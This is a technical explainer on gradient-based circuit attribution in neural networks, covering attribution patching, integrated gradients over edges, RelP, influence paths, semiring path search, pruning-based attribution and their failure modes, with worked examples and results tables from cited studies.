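Activation patching needs a separate run for every node or edge. Even GPT-2 small has 32,491 edges between its components (Hanna, Pezzelle and Belinkov, 2024, *Have Faith in Faithfulness*). Neel Nanda proposed attribution patching, which uses gradients to estimate all the effects at once.

Let L(z) be the output measure as a function of one node's value z. The patch changes z to z′. A Taylor expansion around the original value gives

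L(z′) = L(z) + (z′ − z) · ∂L/∂z + higher-order terms

Dropping the higher-order terms leaves the estimated effect of the patch:

node score = (z′ − z) · ∂L/∂z

One forward pass on each prompt provides z and z′ for every node, and one backward pass provides all the gradients.

The version for edges relies on the structure of the residual stream. If node u feeds node v, the input of v is a sum that includes the output of u. Changing what u sends to v by z′ᵤ − zᵤ changes the input of v by exactly that amount, so

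edge score = (z′ᵤ − zᵤ) · ∂L/∂(input of v)

Every edge into v uses the same gradient, so a single backward pass is still enough. The scores of the edges leaving u add up to u's node score. An edge score covers every route from v to the output, so it doesn't isolate a single path.

The estimate fails for the earlier function f = eˣ + (x − y)·y at x = 2 and y = 1. Replacing y with 0 lowers the output by 1, but the node score is zero because the gradient with respect to y is zero. The second-order term, ½ · (−2) · (−1)² = −1, accounts for the whole effect. The two edge scores, −1 and +1, are exact because the function is linear in each use of y separately.

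The choice of output measure can also make the estimate useless. Some researchers use the KL divergence, which measures how far the model's probabilities have moved from the original ones. Before any patch, it is at its minimum of zero, so its gradient is also zero and so is every score. Syed, Rager and Conmy (2023) avoided it for this reason in *Attribution Patching Outperforms Automated Circuit Discovery*.

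### How closely the estimate tracks patching

Syed and colleagues compared edge scores with real patching effects in a small model that completes the documentation of Python functions. The two matched poorly, with a straight-line fit explaining about a quarter of the variation (R² = 0.27). They concluded from the line's slope of 0.531 that the scores made effects look about twice as large as they were.

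They examined the worst overestimate by moving that edge's value gradually from clean to corrupted. The logit difference followed a concave curve whose slope was greatest at the start, so attribution patching, which extends the initial slope in a straight line, overestimates the effect. The other outliers they examined had the same shape, and all these edges started at the embeddings. They suspect that a blend of two embeddings is an abnormal input for the model.

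Yet the edge scores were good at recovering circuits that researchers had found by hand. On two of three tasks, they beat ACDC, an algorithm that patches edges repeatedly and removes the unimportant ones. Recovering a circuit only requires ranking its edges above the many that do almost nothing, which is easier than estimating each edge's effect. Syed and colleagues acknowledge that the circuits found by hand are imperfect.

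### Averaging gradients over edges

Hanna and colleagues applied integrated gradients to edges. They keep the same difference in the source node's value, but average the gradient over several inputs between the corrupted and clean prompts:

edge score = (z′ᵤ − zᵤ) · the average of ∂L/∂(input of v) at e′ + (k/m)(e − e′), for k = 1 to m

Here e and e′ are the embeddings of the clean and corrupted prompts. The experiments used m = 5. The embeddings move in a straight line, but the values inside the network generally don't, so scores for internal edges need not have the sum property. Averaging does solve the problem with KL divergence, since the divergence's gradient is not zero at the blended inputs.

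To compare methods, they built circuits from the top-scoring edges, gave all other edges their corrupted values, and measured faithfulness, or how closely the circuit reproduces the whole model's output. They scaled the result so that 1 matches the whole model on the clean prompt and 0 matches it on the corrupted prompt.

Across six tasks in GPT-2 small, averaging matched or beat the single gradient. The difference was large for verb agreement, as in "The keys on the cabinet are". Single-gradient circuits scored zero until they had 1,000 edges, partly because they missed the edge from the embeddings to the first MLP layer, which averaging scored highly. But on the indirect object task, both gradient methods levelled off at about 0.6, while circuits chosen by real patching quickly passed 0.8.

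The improvement doesn't come from estimating patching much more accurately. Scores from averaged gradients correlated better with patching effects, above 0.8 on every task, but their typical error was hardly smaller, and their ranking of all edges agreed less with patching than the single-gradient ranking did. Averaging was generally better only among the top 50 or so edges, which matter most in a small circuit. Averaging just two gradients, one from each prompt, did about as well on every task except verb agreement.

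Hanna and colleagues also found that overlap with a known circuit is an unreliable measure of success. On the indirect-object task, the smallest single-gradient circuit with at least 90% of the hand-found circuit's components had 0% output faithfulness. On a task about choosing a later year, the equivalent circuit had 51%. A circuit can contain nearly all the right components and still fail because it lacks one essential edge.

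Overlap between circuits for different tasks was also misleading. The circuit for naming a capital's country and the circuit for naming a category (diamonds are gems) had a node overlap of 0.58 (shared nodes divided by all nodes in either circuit). The category circuit had a faithfulness of 0.61 on the capitals task, but the capitals circuit scored only 0.2 on the category task. Across all pairs of tasks, overlap and faithfulness had a correlation of 0.86, though much of that is unsurprising because circuits that share almost nothing rarely work on each other's tasks.

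Edge attribution patching and its integrated-gradient version remain standard tools. *Localizing Anchoring Pathways in Language Models* (2026) describes both in a study of how irrelevant numbers influence a model's answers.

### RelP

Rezaei Jafari, Eberle and colleagues (2025), in *RelP*, keep the single backward pass but replace some of its derivatives with rules from layer-wise relevance propagation, an older method for dividing an output among its inputs. The score has the same form as in attribution patching:

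node score = (z′ − z) · ρ

The coefficient ρ replaces the gradient. In their main experiments, the rules change three kinds of operation:

- **Normalisation:** the divisor stays constant.
- **Activation functions:** GELU, a common one, multiplies its input x by a factor that depends on x. The rule holds that factor constant, so the local slope becomes the average slope between zero and x.
- **Multiplicative gates:** some models multiply two varying values together. Gradient times input would count the product twice, so the rule halves it.

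The experiments left attention patterns free to change. Rezaei Jafari and colleagues measured how well the scores correlated with activation patching on 100 pairs of indirect-object prompts. Four of their eight models show the range of results:

| Model | MLP outputs: gradient / RelP | Attention outputs: gradient / RelP | Residual stream: gradient / RelP |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Small | 0.195 / 0.992 | 0.979 / 0.962 | 0.753 / 0.968 |
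| GPT-2 Large | 0.006 / 0.956 | 0.461 / 0.965 | 0.740 / 0.853 |
| Gemma2-2B | 0.910 / 0.952 | 0.942 / 0.956 | 0.391 / 0.769 |
| Qwen2-7B | 0.471 / 0.622 | 0.395 / 0.569 | 0.230 / 0.549 |

RelP had the higher correlation in 23 of the 24 comparisons across eight models. The largest rise was from 0.006 to 0.956, for MLP outputs in GPT-2 Large. For attention outputs, the gradient was usually good already. RelP did worst on Qwen2-7B, the largest model tested, with correlations of 0.55 to 0.62. This raises a concern about using it on today's much larger models, though one model is not enough to establish a trend.

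A high correlation also doesn't guarantee that the scores are the right size, and the result may not carry over to other tasks. Rezaei Jafari and colleagues tested only small and medium-sized models, on tasks with ready-made pairs of prompts and single-token answers.

Rezaei Jafari and colleagues also tested verb agreement, using circuits built from features, which are learned, sparsely active units each meant to represent one concept. RelP circuits had about the same output faithfulness as circuits from integrated gradients with ten steps, but RelP needed only a fraction of the computation.

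### What each method costs

For one pair of prompts, the methods need roughly the following numbers of passes through the model:

| Method | Forward passes | Backward passes |
|---|---|---|
| Activation patching of N nodes or edges | N + 2 | 0 |
| Path patching from N heads to one set of receivers | 2N + 2 | 0 |
| Attribution patching of all nodes or edges | 2 | 1 |
| Integrated gradients over all edges, m steps | m + 1 | m |
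| RelP | 2 | 1 |

Patching every edge of GPT-2 small therefore takes 32,493 forward passes per pair, while attribution patching takes two forward passes and one backward pass. Integrated gradients with five steps takes six forward and five backward passes. A variant that interpolates the values of internal nodes instead of the embeddings has to handle the layers one after another, so it needs more compute for deeper models. Hanna and colleagues found that this variant performed about as well as their version that interpolates the embeddings.

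Syed and colleagues combined the approaches by using attribution patching to discard most edges in the Python model and then running ACDC on the rest. This recovered the known circuit better than attribution patching alone, and they recommend the same order for future work.

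## Scoring single paths and sets of paths

An edge score covers every path from that edge to the output. To score a single path, researchers multiply the local derivatives along it. In a small enough network, they can do this for every path and rank the results.

### Ranking every path in an LSTM

Lu, Mardziel and colleagues (2020), in *Influence Paths for Characterizing Subject-Verb Number Agreement in LSTM Language Models*, ranked all the paths in an LSTM to study how it makes a verb agree with its subject when another noun stands between them, as "tree" does in "The boys behind the tree run". An LSTM is a type of network that reads text one word at a time and was common before transformers. Each layer carries a memory, called the cell state, from one word to the next, and "gates" control what enters and leaves it. The model they studied had two layers of 650 units.

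To isolate grammatical number, they took the midpoint between the embeddings of "boy" and "boys" as a noun with no number. The output measure was the score of the correct verb form minus the score of the wrong one. Each path then gets this score:

path influence = the average, over inputs between the neutral noun and the real one, of the product of the local derivatives along the path

This is integrated gradients applied to one path at a time. The path scores, multiplied by the change in the embedding, add up to the change in output, so the sum property holds.

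One path always came first:

| Words between subject and verb | Number of paths | Top path's share of positive influence, singular / plural subject |
|---|---|---|
| None | 16 | 47% / 33% |
| Prepositional phrase | 6,946 | 10% / 5% |
| Prepositional phrase and adverb | 41,561 | 7% / 3% |

The path leads from the subject up to the second layer's cell state, stays there until the verb is due, and then goes to the output. Its 3% share of the positive influence is large for one of 41,561 paths, since an equal split would give each about 0.002%, but the remaining 97% flows through other paths. Lu and colleagues divided the cell-state part of the path into its 650 units and found that two units consistently carried the most influence. Earlier researchers had found the same two by ablation.

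The noun in between uses the equivalent route, and its influence is negative if its number differs from the subject's. To test these scores, the researchers fixed parts of the model at their average values and measured accuracy on sentences with a prepositional phrase:

| What still varies with the sentence | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Everything (the original model) | 87% |
| Only the subject's top path | 70% |
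| Everything except the subject's top path | 51% |
| Everything except the other noun's top path | 93% |

Guessing would give 50%, so the model can't do the task without the subject's path. Lu and colleagues conclude that this path accounts for most of the model's handling of number. That seems a little overstated, because with this path alone the model gets only about halfway from guessing to its full accuracy. Removing the other noun's path made the model more accurate (last row), which confirms that this path, as its negative scores indicated, caused some of the model's errors. The gain came from sentences in which the two nouns differ in number, where accuracy rose from 74% to 94% with a singular subject and from 80% to 92% with a plural one.

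### Patterns: many paths with one score

The number of paths grows exponentially with the length of the sentence, and even a small BERT has far too many to rank, so Lu and colleagues score sets of paths. Their "influence pattern" is a sequence of nodes that represents every path passing through those nodes in that order, whatever route the path takes between them. The pattern's influence is the sum of its paths' influences.

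The chain rule makes this sum cheap to compute. Take a pattern with a source s, one chosen node a and a target t:

influence of [s, a, t] = the average over inputs of (da/ds) · (dt/da)

Each factor is a full gradient, which backpropagation can compute without listing any paths. To see why the product is right, suppose three paths lead from s to a, with influences p₁, p₂ and p₃, and two lead from a to t, with influences q₁ and q₂. They combine into six paths from s to t, and multiplying out (p₁ + p₂ + p₃)(q₁ + q₂) gives one product for each. A longer pattern has one factor for each pair of neighbouring nodes. If the nodes are vectors, as they are in BERT, the factors are matrices.

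Averaging slopes over inputs and then multiplying them along a path generally gives a different result from multiplying first and then averaging. Suppose that one edge has slope 2 for the first half of the inputs and 0 for the second half, and that the next edge has slope 0 for the first half and 2 for the second. Each slope averages 1, so the product of the averages is 1, even though the path has no influence for any input. *LIG* (2026) multiplies scores that have already been averaged. For each attention head in a layer, it multiplies an integrated-gradients score for the attention step by another for the MLP step, then sums the products over heads. It compares this sum with a score for the whole layer to check whether the two are consistent.

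### Finding a pattern by greedy search

Guided pattern refinement, the search that Lu and colleagues use, starts with the pattern [s, t], which includes every path. It then goes through the layers in order, trying every node in each layer and keeping the one that gives the pattern the most influence. For a word whose total influence on the output is negative, it looks for the pattern with the most negative influence instead.

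Consider a toy graph with two nodes in each of two layers. The edges from s to a₁ and a₂ and from b₁ and b₂ to t all have a local derivative of 1. The middle edges differ, so they alone determine the path influences:

| Path | Influence |
|---|---|
| s → a₁ → b₁ → t | 4 |
| s → a₁ → b₂ → t | 2 |
| s → a₂ → b₁ → t | 5 |
| s → a₂ → b₂ → t | −1 |

The full gradient is 10. In the first layer, the search compares [s, a₁, t], with influence 4 + 2 = 6, and [s, a₂, t], with influence 5 − 1 = 4. It keeps a₁. In the second layer, it compares influences of 4 and 2, keeps b₁, and returns the path s → a₁ → b₁ → t.

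The strongest path, with influence 5, runs through a₂. The search rejected a₂ because a negative path partly cancelled the positive one, and it never goes back to a layer it has finished. Not going back keeps the search fast. A ten-word sentence in the small BERT has 100,000 coarse paths from any one word, and the search tries only about 50 candidates.

Lu and colleagues checked for this kind of failure by comparing each of 100 greedy patterns with 1,000 random alternatives. On average, the greedy pattern beat 999.96 of them. This makes a badly wrong choice unlikely, but a random sample of 1,000 paths out of 100,000 would usually exclude a handful of better ones.

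The search runs twice. The first search uses the coarse graph and keeps one node per layer. This fixes the word positions the path visits but allows any attention head or bypass between them. The second search picks one attention head or bypass for each layer, leaving a single path.

Of the attention heads and bypasses chosen, 75.4% were bypasses. For a subject noun, the path typically stays at the noun's position through the early layers and crosses to the verb's position in the last layer. Methods that trace information using only attention weights would miss most of this route.

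The patterns also showed the model getting the right answer for the wrong reason. In sentences like "The farmer that the assistants love [is/are] old", the verb "love" pushed the model towards "is", as a singular noun would. "Hate" had the same effect, but "like" had a much weaker one. The model was right in 100% of these sentences with "love", 99% with "hate" and 82% with "like".

### How much of BERT the patterns account for

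To test the patterns, Lu and colleagues kept only the nodes on patterns from words with positive influence and measured the reduced model's accuracy. The tasks were four kinds of verb agreement, choosing reflexive pronouns by number ("himself" or "themselves") and by gender ("himself" or "herself"), and classifying film reviews as positive or negative. The last column shows results for a baseline called conductance, in which the most influential node is chosen in each layer separately.

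| Task | Original model | Coarse patterns | Single paths | Conductance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Verb, object clause | 0.96 | 0.96 | 0.70 | 0.93 |
| Verb, subject clause | 1.00 | 0.99 | 0.62 | 0.91 |
| Verb, reported speech | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.56 | 0.88 |
| Verb, prepositional phrase | 1.00 | 0.96 | 0.65 | 0.90 |
| Pronoun number | 0.83 | 0.98 | 0.78 | 0.71 |
| Pronoun gender | 0.73 | 0.99 | 0.89 | 0.95 |
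| Sentiment | 0.92 | 0.97 | 0.86 | 0.94 |

Random coarse patterns scored 0.52 to 0.60, so the choice of nodes matters. Tracing the strongest attention weights did little better than random on most tasks. But conductance scored close to the coarse patterns on every task except pronoun number, so most of the accuracy doesn't depend on searching for paths. Single paths did much worse than coarse patterns, especially on verb agreement, so the many routes between the chosen nodes evidently matter, even if one is stronger than the rest.

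On pronoun gender, the reduced model was right 99% of the time and the original only 73%. The reduced model can therefore have repeated at most one in 27 of the original's errors, so the patterns can't explain most of the original's mistakes. The same was true of the GPT-2 circuits that Zhang and colleagues tested.

The selection rule explains how the pruned model can beat the original. The method measures influence towards the correct answer, so it must be given that answer, and the test keeps only words that push towards it. In separate figures, the original model chose the right pronoun in only 32% of sentences with a male subject and a female noun between the subject and the pronoun. Dropping the paths from the female noun would presumably correct many of those errors. Conductance, which uses the same output measure, also beat the original model on this task.

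A pattern also doesn't need to carry much of the influence to reach high accuracy, because accuracy depends only on which of two answers scores higher. Suppose the positive influences in a sentence add up to 8 and the negative ones to −10. The total is −2, and the model gets the answer wrong. If a pattern keeps only a quarter of the positive influence and none of the negative, its total is +2, and the answer is right.

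Across the six grammar tasks, the model's average margin in favour of the correct answer tended to be larger when the patterns varied less from one sentence to the next (a correlation of −0.92). Patterns built from attention weights showed no such relationship. Six tasks are very few for a correlation, but this result doesn't depend on running a reduced model.

### Finding the strongest path exactly

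Like greedy search, Du and colleagues' method avoids listing paths, but it finds the strongest path exactly. It does this by changing the arithmetic of backpropagation. Backpropagation can share work between paths because a(b + c) = ab + ac. Any other pair of operations with this property will work, and a set of numbers with two such operations is called a semiring. If the algorithm takes the maximum where it would normally add, it returns the largest path product instead of the sum of all path products. The number of steps still grows only with the number of edges.

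Negative derivatives complicate this because multiplying by a negative number reverses the order. For example, 3 is larger than 2, but −3 is smaller than −2. Du and colleagues therefore store the values of both the most positive and the most negative path from each node to the output, and swap them when an edge has a negative derivative.

For the earlier function f = eˣ + (x − y)·y at x = 2 and y = 1, the algorithm returns both paths from y, with values +1 and −1, so it can show that an input matters even if its paths cancel exactly.

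The method finds the strongest path at only one input. Lu and colleagues average over many inputs, which they point out rules out an efficient exact search, since the strongest path at one input may be weak at another. Researchers can therefore find the exact strongest path using the gradient at one input, with the weaknesses of plain gradients, or approximate the strongest path for an average over inputs.

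Du and colleagues first tried the method on a task where they knew roughly what the model should do. They trained a one-layer transformer to decide whether the first number in a sequence appears again later, which it should do by comparing the first number's query with the keys of the others. The strongest paths ran through the query for the first number and the keys for the rest, and the highest value was for the key of the repeated number.

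They then ran the small BERT on 670 sentences with distracting nouns. For the subject noun, the strongest path mostly used bypasses until the last layer and then went through attention, as Lu and colleagues had found with greedy search. The new method also separates the parts of the attention mechanism, and 76% of the last-layer gradient went through the keys. A trace with frozen attention patterns would leave this route out, because keys affect only where a head attends.

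### Measuring how spread out the paths are

The strongest of billions of paths may still carry almost none of the gradient. Du and colleagues measure how concentrated the gradient is with entropy. Let g be the influence of a path, and let Z be the sum of |g| over all paths. Each path's share is |g|/Z, and

entropy = −(the sum over all paths of share × log share)

Entropy is zero if one path carries everything and highest if all paths carry equal amounts, regardless of sign. For y in the example, each of the two paths has a share of ½, so the entropy is log 2, or one bit.

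A second semiring computes this without listing the paths. Each edge with derivative w carries the pair (|w|, |w| log |w|). Pairs add in the obvious way, and they multiply by a rule like the product rule for derivatives:

(a, b) × (c, d) = (ac, ad + bc)

Since the log of a product is the sum of the logs, multiplying the pairs along a path gives (|g|, |g| log |g|). Adding these over all paths gives Z and a second total, S, and the entropy is log Z − S/Z. In the example, every derivative along the two paths from y has size 1, so each path contributes (1, 0). The totals are Z = 2 and S = 0, so the entropy is again log 2.

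Entropy is harder to interpret. Du and colleagues expected it to be higher on harder tasks, because a model would need more paths to solve them, but their experiments with small transformers contradicted this. On tasks with two possible answers, entropy tended to fall as difficulty rose, and on a family of counting tasks it fell and then rose again. In BERT, the number of distracting nouns made little or no difference to entropy after they controlled for sentence length. Entropy does rise with sentence length and network size, so comparing it across inputs or models can be misleading.

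The method is also slower in practice than its step count suggests. Their software took up to several minutes per sentence on the small BERT, partly because they wrote it for readability. They suggest extending the method to find the k strongest paths instead of only the strongest.

### Gradients of a pruned image network

Research on image classifiers approached the problem from the other direction, by removing neurons first and computing a gradient afterwards. In PruneGrad, the method of Khakzar, Baselizadeh and colleagues (2019), in *Improving Feature Attribution through Input-specific Network Pruning*, each neuron's score for a given image is

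neuron score = |activation × gradient|

PruneGrad scores each neuron by the absolute value of gradient times input, using the neuron's activation as the input. It removes the lowest-scoring neurons and computes the gradient of the smaller network's output with respect to the pixels. That gradient sums over all the remaining paths, so PruneGrad selects a set of paths without scoring any path individually.

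In ResNet-50, a standard image classifier, pruning about half the neurons had no effect on the output, and pruning 70% changed it by about 15%. Plain gradients highlighted much of the background, while the pruned network's gradients concentrated on the object. Khakzar and colleagues tested the maps by deleting the highest-scoring pixels from every image and retraining the network. Accuracy fell further with PruneGrad than with plain gradients, so the pixels PruneGrad scored highest contained more of the useful information. Pruning beyond about 80% started to remove important neurons too. The pruned network's gradient shows which parts of the image the retained neurons depend on. The researchers acknowledge that it doesn't describe how sensitive the original network is to small changes.

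### Why matching the output is not enough

PruneGrad's stated goal is to find a small set of neurons that leaves the output unchanged. Two years later, much the same group found a problem with that goal in *Neural Response Interpretation through the Lens of Critical Pathways* (Khakzar, Baselizadeh and colleagues, 2021). The paper studies networks of ReLU neurons, which output zero whenever their input is negative. A neuron at zero is "dead" for a given image and contributes nothing to the original output, but removing other neurons can activate it. For example, if a and b are both 1, a neuron that computes max(0, a − 2b) outputs zero. If pruning removes b, the neuron outputs 1, and the rest of the network receives a signal that was absent from the original.

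To show how far this can go, they wrote an algorithm that deliberately spares dead neurons by removing, at each step, the least important neuron that is still active. They ran it on VGG-16, another image classifier, until only 10% of the neurons were left. The pruned network preserved the original response, but about 69% of its neurons had been dead in the original network and so had played no part in producing that response.

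This algorithm was designed to fail, so the 69% figure is weak evidence of how often pruning goes wrong in practice. An existing method that learns a gate for each neuron did much better when all the gates started fully open, with about 8% dead neurons. When the gates started at random values, its selections differed much more from the originally active neurons. The result therefore depended on the gates' starting values, which are unrelated to the image.

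Khakzar and colleagues propose choosing neurons by their contribution to the original output, using either PruneGrad's score or integrated gradients. Both methods give a dead neuron a score of zero, so it can't be selected. They also freeze the unselected neurons at their original values instead of setting them to zero. This changes nothing in the network, so dead neurons stay inactive. They prove that the frozen network is exactly linear in some region around the image. Its gradient is therefore constant there, whereas a full network's gradient can change sharply with tiny changes to the image.

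### Skill paths in GPT-2

Chen, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Skill Path*, look for chains of components that carry out one general skill in GPT-2 small. They study three skills of increasing complexity: passing on information from the previous token, induction, and in-context learning (picking up a pattern from examples in the prompt). They argue that real text always requires several skills at once, so an ordinary circuit found on such text will include parts unrelated to the skill being studied.

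The method has three steps. The first splits up each MLP layer, which normally processes the sum of its inputs together:

mlp(attention + stream) = mlp(attention) + mlp(stream) + compensation

The compensation term is the difference between the MLP's output on the full input and the sum of its outputs on the separate inputs. If the MLP squared its input, with 3 from attention and 2 from the stream, the full output would be 25, which splits into 9 for attention, 4 for the stream and 12 for compensation. The split is exact, but it puts nearly half of the output in a term that belongs to neither input alone. Chen and colleagues leave the compensation terms out of their paths, so a skill path omits these interactions between inputs. The terms it does include come from running the MLP on partial inputs that it never receives alone in the real model.

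The second step finds circuits with a standard pruning algorithm, for batches of ten texts at a time. The third filters the paths in those circuits by comparing each text with two altered versions. One keeps the background but removes the occasion to use the skill, and the other keeps only the last token, to catch predictions the model makes from that token alone. A path's score is

skill effect = the share of samples in which the path is in the original text's circuit but in neither altered text's circuit

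Paths that score above a threshold count as skill paths. The score measures how regularly a path appears, not how strongly it influences the output.

Skill paths can't reproduce the model's output by themselves, because they leave out the background on purpose. Chen and colleagues therefore tested them by removal. They took paths out of the circuits and counted how often the circuits still gave the model's original answer:

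| Paths removed | Answers preserved, across six sets of texts |
|---|---|
| 50 random paths | 46–62% |
| 500 random paths | 18–30% |
| The skill's own paths (325–622) | 0–1% |
| Another skill's paths | 0–8% |

The skill paths are clearly more important than random ones, but the circuits are fragile, because removing 50 random paths changed around half the answers. In the last row, removing any skill's paths broke all the other skills, which is a bigger problem for the idea that each set of paths belongs to a particular skill. Chen and colleagues argue that complex skills contain simpler ones, which would explain the result if every skill needs the same simple paths. But we would see the same result if the filter had mostly found general-purpose paths that GPT-2 uses for almost everything.

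They cite the overlap between skills as support for the first explanation. In their skill paths, 74% of the edges for induction also appear among those for the previous-token skill, compared with 19% in the ordinary circuits. A task that compares numbers shared only 13% of its edges with induction, so the paths aren't all the same. However, the claim that induction contains the simpler skill depends on the reverse figure, the share of previous-token edges that also appear in induction. The evidence is also limited to GPT-2 small, and the computation needed for the search grows with the square of both the number of layers and the number of components in each.

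## When gradients, patching and a few paths give the same answer

Gradients, patching and path scores all agree in one kind of network. A small example with three parallel paths shows what can go wrong outside it:

y = 3x − 2x + 4·min(x, 1)

The first path multiplies x by 3, the second multiplies it by −2, and the third caps it at 1 and multiplies the result by 4. At x = 2, the paths contribute 6, −4 and 4, so the output is 6. At the baseline, x = 0, the output is 0.

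Patching x from 2 to 0 therefore changes the output by 6. But the gradient at x = 2 is 1, because the third path is flat above x = 1 and the other two have slopes of 3 and −2, so gradient times input gives 2. Integrated gradients averages the slope between 0 and 2. The third path has a slope of 4 for half of that range and 0 for the other half, which averages 2. The average slope of the whole function is therefore 3, and multiplying it by the change in x gives a score of 6.

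| Path | Score from the slope at x = 2 | Score from the average slope |
|---|---|---|
| 3x | 6 | 6 |
| −2x | −4 | −4 |
| 4·min(x, 1) | 0 | 4 |
| Sum | 2 | 6 |

At x = 2, keeping only the top path gives an output of 6, which matches the network only because the two dropped paths cancel. Adding the −2x path lowers the output to 2, so the larger trace is less accurate. The one-path version matches the network only at x = 0 and x = 2. At x = 1 it gives 3 when the network gives 5, and at x = 3 it gives 9 when the network gives 7.

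### The affine case

The measures agree if every node is affine between the baseline and the input. This means that the node's value is a constant plus a weighted sum of its inputs, with weights that don't change. Each path then has a fixed influence w, the product of the weights along it, and

F(x) − F(x′) = (x − x′) · (w₁ + w₂ + …)

The left side is, up to sign, the effect of patching x to its baseline value x′, and the right side is the gradient times the change in x. The nodes' constant terms cancel because they are the same at x and x′. Integrated gradients gives the same value because it averages a slope that is constant here. For patching inside the network, the nodes must also stay affine in the mixed states that patching creates, where some nodes keep their original values and others have replacements.

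Pruning a path means leaving it at its baseline value. In the affine case, this gives

pruning error = the signed sum of the dropped paths' contributions

where a path's contribution is its influence times the change in x. Real transformers aren't affine, though attribution graphs come closer by freezing the attention patterns and the normalisation.

Even in the affine case, dropping a small share of the total need not cause a small error. Suppose that three paths contribute +50, −30 and −15, which sum to 5. Ignoring signs, they total 95, and the last path makes up only 16% of that. Dropping it moves the result from 5 to 20. In general,

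relative error ≤ dropped share × (total ignoring signs / size of the signed total)

If all paths have the same sign, the factor in brackets is 1 and the dropped share is a fair guide to the error. Here the factor is 95/5 = 19, so a dropped share of 16% becomes an error of 300%. The formula gives only an upper limit. In the first example, the error was zero even though the two dropped paths made up 57% of the total.

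### Saturation

The third path in that example is saturated at x = 2, so its local slope is zero even though it contributes 4. Patching captures this contribution because it makes the full change. A gradient can underestimate or overestimate the effect, depending on where it is computed. It predicts a change of 2 when computed at x = 2, and a change of 10 at x = 0, where the slope is 5. In the overestimated edge that Syed and colleagues traced, the slope was also steepest at the starting point.

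Saturation is common in transformer attention. If a position has an attention weight of 0.993 and a patched key lowers its matching score by 10 points, the gradient predicts that the weight will fall by 0.066. The true fall is 0.987, about 15 times as large.

Kramár, Lieberum and colleagues (2024) found in *AtP* that attribution patching missed many important queries and keys in the open model Pythia-12B, apparently for this reason. To correct this, they recompute the attention weights exactly with the patched query or key and use the gradient only for the rest of the network. Doing this for all queries and keys together takes less compute than two extra forward passes, and in the case they plotted, it removed most of the misses among attention nodes.

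Curvature can also build up elsewhere. Zhang and Wang (2026), in *When Attribution Patching Lies*, write the error of the gradient estimate as

patching effect − gradient estimate = ½ · δᵀHδ + remainder

Here δ is the change in the node's value, and H contains the second derivatives of the output measure, which describe how the slope changes. In the affine case, both terms are zero. Zhang and Wang compute the first term with one extra backward pass. They found that the curvature through the whole network was 2 to 66 times that of the patched neuron's own activation function, with almost no correlation between the two. So you can't tell whether the patched neuron's score is reliable by looking at that neuron alone.

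They measured the average error for the five components with the largest patching effects, as a percentage of the range of true effects:

| Model and task | Gradient | One correction | Correction in five steps | Integrated gradients, ten steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, indirect object | 18.1 | 12.0 | 3.0 | 3.3 |
| Pythia-410M, indirect object | 22.3 | 47.5 | 18.0 | 17.3 |
| Gemma-2-2B, factual recall | 51.7 | 43.2 | 40.7 | 40.6 |
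| Llama-3.1-8B, indirect object | 19.8 | 8.4 | 3.5 | too expensive |

The single correction made Pythia-410M worse because the patches were too large for a quadratic approximation. The Gemma result is harder to explain, because integrating the gradient over the change in a single component should reproduce the patching effect exactly, given enough steps. Two approximations levelled off at almost the same error, about 41%, so coarse steps are probably not the cause. The way the experiment measured the effects may be responsible, in which case the table overstates the error due to curvature.

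Errors of this size can change which heads are included in a circuit. Patching ranked one GPT-2 head that detects repeated words 7th, but the gradient underestimated its effect by a factor of 4.4 and ranked it 27th. A circuit made of the top 20 heads by gradient would leave it out. The correction moved it up to 12th.

Zhang and Wang also use the size of the correction, relative to the gradient estimate, as a warning score. In Pythia-410M, their recommended threshold caught 89% of the estimates that were off by more than half, but only 36% of the flagged estimates were off by that much. The score can also miss a sharp bend in the function. In the three-path example, the second derivative at x = 2 is zero, so the correction would be zero and would trigger no warning, although the estimate is 2 and the true effect is 6. Their theory excludes such cases by assuming that the function is smooth.

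### Cancellation

Cancellation hides paths and also magnifies small errors. Suppose a node has a direct effect of +10 and an indirect effect of −9, for a total of 1. If the gradient overstates the indirect effect by 10%, it gives −9.9, and the estimated total is 0.1, which makes the node look a tenth as important as it is.

Kramár and colleagues reduce this problem by blocking the gradient through one layer at a time, recomputing every score, and averaging the absolute values. In the example, blocking the layer that carries the indirect effect would leave an estimate of 10. The method needs an extra backward pass for each layer. The researchers examined the three worst misses that the method corrected among the MLP nodes. In two of them, the direct effect was 5.35 and 12.2 times the total effect, which indicates heavy cancellation. The third had no direct effect, so cancellation between direct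 and indirect effects can't explain it.

Opposing contributions are common even when nobody intervenes. Patrawala, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other*, compared what neighbouring layers add to the residual stream over about 100,000 tokens. In five of seven model families, including Llama 3, Gemma and Qwen2, each layer tended to reverse part of the previous layer's contribution. The average cosine similarity was about −0.2, so a fifth of the later vector's length pointed directly against the earlier one. When they changed the strength of a layer's contribution, the next layer's correction changed roughly in proportion.

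They didn't find this pattern in GPT-2, the source of much of the evidence on circuits, so results from GPT-2 may understate cancellation in newer models. However, two opposing vectors don't necessarily cancel in the logit difference a researcher wants to explain, because the opposing parts may concern other words.

### AND-like and OR-like combinations

Corrupting one value at a time finds all the inputs to an AND gate but can miss those to an OR gate. Restoring one at a time finds all the inputs to an OR gate but can miss those to an AND gate. Gradients have the same limitations. *Towards Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability* (2023) gives a formula for an OR gate built from one ReLU neuron, 1 − max(0, 1 − a − b), where a and b are each 0 or 1. The matching AND gate is max(0, a + b − 1). Both gates output 1 when both inputs are 1, and 0 when both are 0.

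| Measure of a's effect | OR gate | AND gate |
|---|---|---|
| Corrupt a alone, starting from a = b = 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Gradient times change at a = b = 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Restore a alone, starting from a = b = 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Gradient times change at a = b = 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Integrated gradients from a = b = 0 to a = b = 1 | ½ | ½ |

The gradient matches single-node patching in every case, so replacing it with real patching doesn't help. Corrupting both inputs lowers the output of either gate by 1, but the separate effects sum to 0 for the OR gate and 2 for the AND gate. Integrated gradients identifies all the inputs, and its scores sum to the joint effect, but they are identical for the two gates.

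A search that removes edges one at a time keeps only one of two active inputs to an OR gate. Removing the first edge it tries doesn't change the output, so the search discards that edge and then has to keep the other. Only the search order determines which one it keeps. The resulting circuit reproduces the output but is incomplete because it lacks one of the inputs.

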